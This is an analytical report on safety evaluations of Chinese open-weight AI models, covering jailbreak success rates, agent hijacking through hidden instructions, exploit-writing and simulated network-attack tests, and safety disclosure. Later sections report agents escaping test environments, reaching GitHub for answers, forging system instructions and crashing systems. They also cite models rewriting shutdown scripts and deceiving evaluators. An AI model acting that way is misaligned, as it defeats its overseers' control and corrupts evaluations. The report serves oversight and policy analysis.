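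It also isn't known whether the attackers ran the weights themselves or used DeepSeek's service, where the company could have cut them off.

The campaign shows that attackers found a DeepSeek model useful, but not that they chose it for its weak safeguards. ARTEX can also work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who had already combined DeepSeek with Western models earlier in the year. To establish that safeguards were the reason, investigators would need transcripts in which stricter models refused the same instructions. The attackers could also have chosen DeepSeek for its price, its availability in China or the option of running a private copy.

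Other Chinese developers were by then trying to limit how much their models could help hackers. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced offensive abilities, after the government proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. They don't include DeepSeek among these companies. Removing hacking knowledge has an advantage over training refusals, since a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI called this approach a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness.

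### R1 and V4 compared

DeepSeek's flagship has improved most clearly since R1 in refusing direct harmful requests. V4 Pro refused all of them in FAR.AI's test, whereas R1 gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the direct questions in DeepSeek's own test. Part of that difference comes from the questions, since FAR.AI asked about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, which are easy to recognise as dangerous, while DeepSeek's set included milder subjects. But R1 also gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the cyberattack requests in Zhou and colleagues' test, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

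CAISI had used jailbreaks to obtain answers to 94% of malicious requests from R1-0528, and FAR.AI's jailbreaks reached at least 98% with the April preview of V4 Pro. The attacks were different, so the higher figure doesn't mean that resistance fell, but there is no sign that it rose. Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than the preview, but that version still lost at least 40 points under adaptive attack. Huawei's retrained R1 had shown a similar pattern in 2025, when it blocked nearly all ordinary threats but well under half of jailbreaks. DeepSeek seems to have improved its models' handling of ordinary harmful requests, which was already known to be cheap, but to have made much less progress against jailbreaks, which nobody had shown how to resist cheaply.

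DeepSeek also became more open to outside testing. It accepted an assessment that it didn't control, which covered dangerous capabilities missing from its report on R1. But the results arrived more than three months after the release, too late to inform anyone who adopted the model in August.

The four groups' findings don't show whether V4 is better or worse than R1 on two other weaknesses, agent hijacking and political censorship. Concordia AI's five areas did not include agent hijacking, and Fangcun AI did not publish a rate for its finding about deceptive instructions that could be compared with CAISI's results for R1-0528. None of the four groups reported on political censorship.

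## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2: followers that differ

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month later. Each was probably better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. Government testers published results on GLM-5.2 22 days after its release and on Kimi K3 after seven days, whereas their first public report on R1 took 253 days. GLM-5.2 did well at refusing malicious requests and resisting agent hijacking, two tests that R1-0528 had failed badly. But both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks when the testers stated no criminal purpose.

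### Thirty malicious requests

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

GLM-5.2 had done better in some earlier tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it about as good as the leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. CAISI also tested whether models could turn a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

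For its refusal test, CAISI wrote 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The requests covered planning attacks, writing harmful code, sabotage and evading common defences. CAISI first gave them to each model directly, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the one that worked best against that model. In 2025, R1-0528 was tested with only one common jailbreak technique.

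CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, using a separate list of key words for each request. An answer that agreed to help but contained nothing useful would score low.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, even though it had no filter. Even the best of 30 jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. Its exact compliance rate is uncertain because the test used only 30 requests. A model that complied with three of them would have a measured rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 26%. Even 26% is far below the 94% that CAISI measured for R1-0528, but the requests were different, so the size of the improvement isn't known.

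CAISI ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. Results may differ slightly with the uncompressed weights.

### Hijacking and biology

For the hijacking test, CAISI built agents that worked with simulated emails, calendars and documents. It hid instructions in each type of material and gave the attacker four goals, making 12 combinations. For each combination, it used a trial run to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks, then tested that attack on new cases. It recorded whether an agent carried out even part of the attacker's task.

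None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is a strong result for a model without a filter, but Z.ai could have trained it on those attacks.

CAISI therefore also used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. This test covered only one attacker goal and one kind of material, with five runs. GLM-5.2 resisted more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The open-weight models in CAISI's security tests included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, so DeepSeek probably trailed at least one Chinese competitor in protecting agent users.

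GLM-5.2 did worse on biology. It answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show that they would help anyone make a weapon. The American models also ran with their providers' filters, which may explain much of the difference.

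### Refusing the question but doing the task

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University test. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. A model that refuses as many as 30% of such tasks could still refuse none of ten by chance, but GLM-5.2 clearly didn't treat exploit development as forbidden.

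CAISI had included a malicious purpose in its 30 requests because many hacking tasks are dual-use, meaning both attackers and defenders need them. A security team may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix at once, and a criminal may write the same program to break into a computer. If the request includes a plan to rob or sabotage someone, the model has an obvious reason to refuse. Without such a plan, the request contains only the technical task, which looks the same in both cases.

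The length of the work may make refusal less likely too. An agent building an exploit reads code, compiles a program, runs it and studies why it crashed. Programmers do these things every day, so the agent may never reach a step that looks harmful. Training for programming also rewards a model for persisting until the job is done. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 usually refused only when it considered in its reasoning whether the request was safe, and an ordinary-looking programming task gives a model little reason to consider safety.

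CAISI's results don't show which of these explanations matters more, because its two tests differed in both stated purpose and length. CAISI could separate the explanations by repeating the ten exploit tasks with a malicious purpose added. If GLM-5.2 refused, the missing purpose would be the main explanation. If it carried on, its refusals would seem limited to short questions.

The same problem may explain some of the biology results. CAISI describes those questions as sensitive, not malicious, and a biology student could innocently ask many sensitive questions.

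Training the model to refuse all exploit development would stop some attackers, but it would also turn away many defenders. If, say, 99 of every 100 people who asked for an exploit were defenders, the model would refuse all 99 to stop one attacker, who could then download the weights and remove the refusal. Hugging Face ran into this problem when it investigated its July break-in.

OpenAI and Anthropic limit misuse by people who hide their purpose partly by checking who the customer is. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. A company can't do this for a model that anyone can download. To limit this kind of misuse, it has to make the model worse at the dangerous task or withhold the weights. Chinese developers tried both later in the year.

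### Kimi K3 attacks a simulated company

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They ran a limited set of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The table also uses the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

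| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a simulated network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The ExploitBench score is the share of 16 possible achievements that a model reaches across all 41 flaws, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Running such code is the most serious outcome because it can let an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 made more progress than GLM-5.2 but never got that far. (GLM-5.2's score here is three points higher than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points between the two assessments means little.)

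The simulated attack, "The Last Ones", takes place on a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialised knowledge, so Kimi K3's average of 17 steps doesn't amount to half the work.

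Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%, so ten attempts are too few to tell how reliable Kimi K3 is. Someone with a private copy could also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65%.

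UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack. Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained an attack route that its designers had deliberately included. On a real network, nine failed attempts might alert the victim before the tenth succeeded.

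Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on the simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities, but customers get those models with the filters on. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model whose filters block the work.

Kimi K3 also broke out of one of UK AISI's test environments, according to Ding and Anderson. Unlike American models in similar incidents that summer, it did not try to break into other companies' websites, but researchers said the episode showed a lack of cybersecurity controls.

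None of this shows that Kimi K3 refuses less than GLM-5.2. Both models helped with exploit development, the only kind of request for which both assessments report safeguard results. Kimi K3 might also refuse openly malicious questions, but the joint assessment has no equivalent of CAISI's 30 requests. It also doesn't cover hijacking, biology or political censorship. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored about as badly as R1-0528 on censorship in Chinese. The best evidence of a difference between the two companies is indirect. In CAISI's security tests, GLM-5.2 appeared to outperform Kimi K2.6, among other models.

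### Why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking

Kimi K3 did well on general tests but much worse on exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Claude's answers would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few of exploit development.

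If this is right, the filters on a closed model also limit what its imitators can learn. But the test results don't establish that Moonshot distilled Fable, and UK AISI and CAISI don't offer this explanation. Kimi K3 could equally have been weak at hacking because Moonshot concentrated on other skills. Hacking was also one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker areas.

Developers can also catch up without distillation. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 after the same base model was given more training on practical tasks. A developer that can build its own exercises and check the results by running the code doesn't need to train on answers from another company's model.

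### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and offered it through its own services, but withheld the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company wanted two more weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls.

Z.ai was worried because GLM-5.3 did much better than GLM-5.2 on tests of exploit writing. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4%, according to Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026). On ExploitGym, it completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Diario TI cautions that these are Z.ai's own results and don't show that GLM-5.3 could carry out a complete attack on a real target.

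CAISI reported a score of 57.2% on ExploitBench for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, less than three points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, but their scores for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April but judged it too risky for general release. If Z.ai's figure is roughly right, less than five months later the public could download a model nearly as good at writing exploits.

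My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's claim that it also used its systems to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, a count made after expert review. Only 53 were public when Z.ai announced the model, and the company was still notifying the affected projects. The delay gave these projects a head start over attackers who might use GLM-5.3 to find the same flaws, but two weeks was probably too short for many of them to write a fix and get it to users.

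The company then released the weights roughly on schedule (IlSoftware.it, *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, 2026). The licence requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review by Z.ai. This could better protect people who use GLM-5.3 through those hosts, but it wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy.

Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay, but it's hard to judge how their work affected the model. Concordia AI later included GLM-5.3 among the models it compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That comparison covers only the finished model, so it can't show what changed in August. Z.ai could show this by publishing the model's refusal rates from before and after the two weeks.

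### Taking hacking out of the training data

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed hacking material from the model's training data and reinforcement-learning exercises but kept the general programming material. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

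To measure the effect of these precautions, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without them. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other version scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed about twice as often. It still succeeded on most of the test, which is unsurprising because much of the work of writing an exploit is ordinary programming.

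K3.1 Pro also beat its predecessor on this test. Its hacking ability was "reduced" compared with what it would otherwise have been, not compared with Kimi K3's. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A follower can meet that standard while releasing a more dangerous model each time, as long as someone else's model remains ahead. The Indian Express noted that nobody outside Moonshot had verified the results.

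Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it released on 4 November. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent left out training material on writing exploits, testing systems by breaking into them, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. Defenders use reverse engineering to study malware, so Hy4 may also be less useful to them.

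Tencent published less evidence about Hy4's safety than Moonshot did about Kimi K3's. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's own specialists found no sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent also said that Hy4 couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. It promised to release a report on its safety tests along with the weights, but released neither on launch day. Without a comparison like Moonshot's, readers can't tell whether filtering made Hy4 worse at hacking or it would have been weak anyway.

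Filtering still limits what an attacker can do with a downloaded copy. Someone who removes GLM-5.2's refusals gets all of its hacking skill, but removing K3.1 Pro's gives them only the skill that Moonshot left in it. UK AISI and CAISI could measure how well filtering works by testing K3.1 Pro and Hy4 on the same exploits and simulated network that they used for Kimi K3.

Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Outsiders can confirm this without testing the model, since there are no weights to download. Withholding them lets Alibaba keep the control that open-weight developers give up. But it also makes commercial sense for a company that wants people to pay for its service, so safety may not have been the main reason.

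### China's draft export rules

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. They proposed banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministries opened the draft to a month of public comment, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

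The ban would cover AI technology that generates malware or alters it automatically. Tools that help find software flaws would face restrictions instead. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the commerce ministry's explanation that criminals and other groups could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies or government systems.

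Large language models would need a licence if they passed any one of three thresholds, on ChinaTalk's reading of the draft.

| Threshold | Chinese models affected |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ computing operations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the world's top ten on a recognised measure | Depends on the ranking |

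GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, so it would fall under the rule only by ranking in a top ten, which could be for performance, usage, training efficiency or safety. Read literally, the rule could require an export licence for a model because it was one of the ten safest in the world. This makes more sense if the government also wants to protect valuable technology, and ChinaTalk counts the controls on large models among those that mainly protect intellectual property.

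The draft wouldn't necessarily end open-weight releases either. It would exempt technology that is already public, and the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, which could leave less time for the kind of review Z.ai carried out.

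Ding and Anderson present the cuts in hacking ability as a response to the government's proposal, but the dates only partly support this. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 two months before the proposal appeared. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after it, and must have filtered the training data before then. The companies may have expected the rules, since Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post in July that analysts expected Beijing to reconsider open weights. They also had other reasons for the cuts, including the attention Mythos had drawn to AI hacking and their own models' rapid improvement at it.

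## How often Chinese developers publish safety tests

Tencent launched Hy4 without the safety report it had promised, and Chinese developers usually launch models without one. In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

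These figures leave 13 releases in neither group, and Reuters doesn't explain them. SemiAnalysis counted only results it could match to a specific model, so the developers of these 13 may have published something less specific. Even if all 13 counted as disclosures, the rate would be only 5.1%.

### What the 3.6% counts

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety didn't count. This is a fairly low bar, because a single refusal rate counts as much as a hundred-page system card.

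SemiAnalysis was stricter about versions. It did not count a flagship model's results for its other sizes and variants, which lowers the percentage. Suppose a developer releases a model in six sizes, each as a base, chat and compressed chat model, for a total of 18 releases. If it publishes thorough safety results only for the largest chat model, its disclosure rate is one in 18, or 5.6%. A developer that publishes the same results for a model with only one version has a rate of 100%, although both did the same amount of testing. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name and divide their versions differently.

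There is still good reason to count each version separately, because a result for one may not hold for another. DeepSeek eventually published safety results for R1 but not for the six distilled models released with it, so a strict count gives one model out of seven. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek's fine-tuning had weakened the refusals of the largest distilled model.

The review also included 116 research models, which few people use. Excluding them would leave 741 product releases and raise the rate to at most 4.2%.

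A separate rate for flagship models would be more informative. Neither Reuters nor Arab 48 gives one, but the totals limit what it could be. Half of all flagships could have had safety results at launch only if the nine companies had released no more than 18 flagships since 2021, an average of two each. DeepSeek alone has released at least five (V3, R1, V3.1, V3.2 and V4 Pro), so Chinese developers almost certainly launched most of their flagships without safety results. If results published after launch are also counted, half of all flagships could have had them as long as the companies released no more than 62, an average of about seven each, which is plausible.

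SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control, a finding that doesn't depend on how versions are counted. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered all three areas that November, but Concordia is an outside consultancy and published the assessment months after the model's release.

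SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major launches, but they also release small models and minor updates, so they would probably also fall well below 100% by the same count. The review shows that Chinese companies rarely publish safety results, but not how far they differ from American ones.

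### Unpublished or untested

Baptista notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that SemiAnalysis measured public disclosure, and that companies may have tested their models privately. Some testing certainly happens out of public view. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. Most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so a business choosing between these models often can't find out which ones did badly.

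Arab 48 reports that DeepSeek claims, in a public document on its training methods, to run safety evaluations and attack tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the model documentation released with V3.2 did not mention any safety evaluation. DeepSeek may run tests without publishing them, but outsiders have no way to check.

Chinese developers have been more open about accidents during training. Colville, an analyst at the research institute ASPI, searched their 2026 technical papers for reports of misbehaving agents. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all described agents that used the network access in their test environments to look for answers elsewhere, including on the code-hosting site GitHub. DeepSeek gave the most detail, reporting that its model reached GitHub even though other routes were blocked, tried to forge official system instructions and crashed internal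 systems. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed the company's systems, but didn't mention that the model tended to leave its test environment to look for answers. The American start-up Frontier Security later saw Kimi K3 go straight to GitHub when a misconfigured test environment allowed it.

These admissions describe incidents rather than test results, so SemiAnalysis may not have counted them. They suggest that DeepSeek is open about some problems. An agent that cheats also spoils its own training, so engineers have a reason to discuss cheating in a technical paper. A bad jailbreak score interests them less and embarrasses the company.

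### What the companies had promised

In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, an alliance of Chinese AI companies published AI Safety Commitments. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that 17 companies endorsed them. That figure doesn't establish whether DeepSeek was among them.

Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, reported that an expanded version in July 2025 added commitments on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice, partly through disclosure and by verifying tests. SemiAnalysis's published totals aren't broken down by year, so they can't show whether disclosure improved afterwards. DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4, both released later, show little sign of improvement.

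It's also unclear who would make the companies keep their promises. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to bodies such as UK AISI, hosted the meeting that launched the expanded version. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and it didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

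Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had made a more specific promise in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories pledged to develop frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a developer usually uses such a framework to name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and to commit to testing whether its models are approaching them. The developer also sets out what protections it will add if they are, and when it would stop a release.

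METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, analysed 12 published policies in 2025. They included those of Naver, from South Korea, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, so publishing such policies had spread well beyond the leading American companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai still had no published framework two years after Seoul. Z.ai has done more since then. In August, Inferential Gap (2026) credited it with two of the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer. One was presumably the delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights.

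### Failing grades for risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For its index, it collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F in the areas they know best. They judge against fixed standards, not against the other companies, and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six areas for an overall score between 0 and 4.3.

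The table gives the overall result and the four areas that bear most directly on testing and disclosure.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
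| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese developers failed in risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. DeepSeek's overall grade was a D in the previous edition.

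Z.ai and Alibaba did much better on current harms, where they beat Meta and came fairly close to OpenAI. That area relies heavily on safety benchmarks, which measure how models behave regardless of what their developers publish. It also includes watermarking and privacy, so Chinese law may have helped. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. Even so, the grades suggest that these two companies' models behave better than their published testing would indicate. DeepSeek got only a D- for current harms, so the same can hardly be true of its models.

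The Future of Life Institute's index and SemiAnalysis's findings both depend largely on what companies choose to publish, so the index doesn't independently confirm those findings. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer its survey, and answering is one of the index's indicators.

The expert panel also criticised the three Chinese developers for leaving safety to the government, and the institute quotes the phrase "complete passivity" from its reviewers. If the companies do little more than the rules require, their safety work depends largely on the content of those rules.

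### What Chinese rules leave out

Capability-based testing measures what dangerous things a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and ties the developer's duties to the result. Baptista reports that SemiAnalysis concluded that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers of frontier models to conduct or publish capability-based risk assessments.

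Public AI services in China must pass a security assessment before they open, but the audits behind those assessments have reportedly concentrated on political content. According to AI Safety in China, the country's first national standards on AI security covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks. A later revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new binding duties for developers.

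On 14 September 2026, the day before SemiAnalysis's cut-off, the Chinese national standards committee TC260 issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, following versions in 2024 and 2025. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the committee issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the 2025 version called for a national AI safety assessment system, but that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature in China and elsewhere.

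TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows that Chinese officials know about the problems that outside testers have found. It warns of models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide what they can do, and it mentions models that rewrote shutdown scripts to keep running. It also acknowledges that users may remove or bypass the safeguards on open models, and that developers can't repair every copy. Its factors for grading risk include a system's level of intelligence, use and scale.

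That last point comes close to capability-based regulation, but the framework only makes recommendations. SemiAnalysis found no requirements in it that depend on a model's capabilities. A developer could train a model that was excellent at hacking and publish its weights without testing for this, and it would not have broken any rule in the framework.

China has gone further with agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a policy issued in May requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. If the final version requires specific tests, it could do more than the framework to make developers test for loss of control.

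Even mandatory testing wouldn't necessarily produce public results. Colville notes that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure either. Z.ai published its own list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said included only flaws that were already public. It later took the list down and announced that future findings would go through state databases. Chinese regulators may know much more about these models than the people who download them.

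### Outside tests of open weights

Outsiders can partly make up for missing reports, because anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without asking the developer. By August 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security. Concordia AI runs a public website that scores 47 frontier models on capability and safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that this website and FAR.AI's jailbreak tests both suggest OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to jailbreak, Google's and xAI's are easier, and Chinese models are easier still.

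In one respect, outsiders have learned more about R1 than about o1, because they could test R1 without a filter. Outside testers also have less reason than developers to choose benchmarks that make a model look good.

These tests can be finished before a model's weights are released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service first, and government testers reported before the weights were due. That order addresses the usual objection that the tests come too late because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

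If a developer waited a month or two after launching a model before releasing its weights, outsiders would have time to find faults while the developer could still correct them in every copy. The developer would lose little by waiting, since customers could use the service in the meantime, but the wait would only help if the developer was willing to delay the release further when the results were bad.

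Outside testers mostly test famous models. Five government reports can't cover 857 releases, and the small versions that people run on their own computers get the least attention. Outsiders also can't test intermediate versions that a developer keeps to itself. Their testing depends on companies publishing weights, which Alibaba has not done for its latest flagship.

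## Does catching up outpace safety work?

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* states a common view of these developers in its title. The testable version of this view is that followers' capability lag shrinks over time while their safeguard gap does not.

A weaker version of the claim that catching up outpaces safety work would hold even if the lag stayed constant. A developer that is always six months behind must be improving as fast as the leaders, so followers could be keeping pace in capability but not in safeguards.

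### Between three and eight months

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

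Epoch's rule favors the followers because a model can count as caught up while scoring slightly lower. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, about two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier and scored 153.5. Epoch's rule may treat that gap as too small to count, which would make the lag shorter. If catching up required a higher score, Kimi K2.6 would have been at least five months behind. Requiring a higher score raises Epoch's average lag from four months to six.

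The UK's AISI measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier only in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Much of the difference between CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro and both groups' figures comes from the choice of model and test. GLM-5.2, released less than two months after V4 Pro's preview, has at least five published estimates.

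| Measure | Model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests in all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal page that applies one public index to models of every date. The two government bodies both found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as a model four months older.

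The length of the task explains part of the spread. AISI's 70 short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, and a model gets five attempts at each. The simulated network attack requires a model to plan and recover from mistakes over a long run. V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking. AISI's headline range therefore makes V4 Pro look more capable than it is. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at long tasks.

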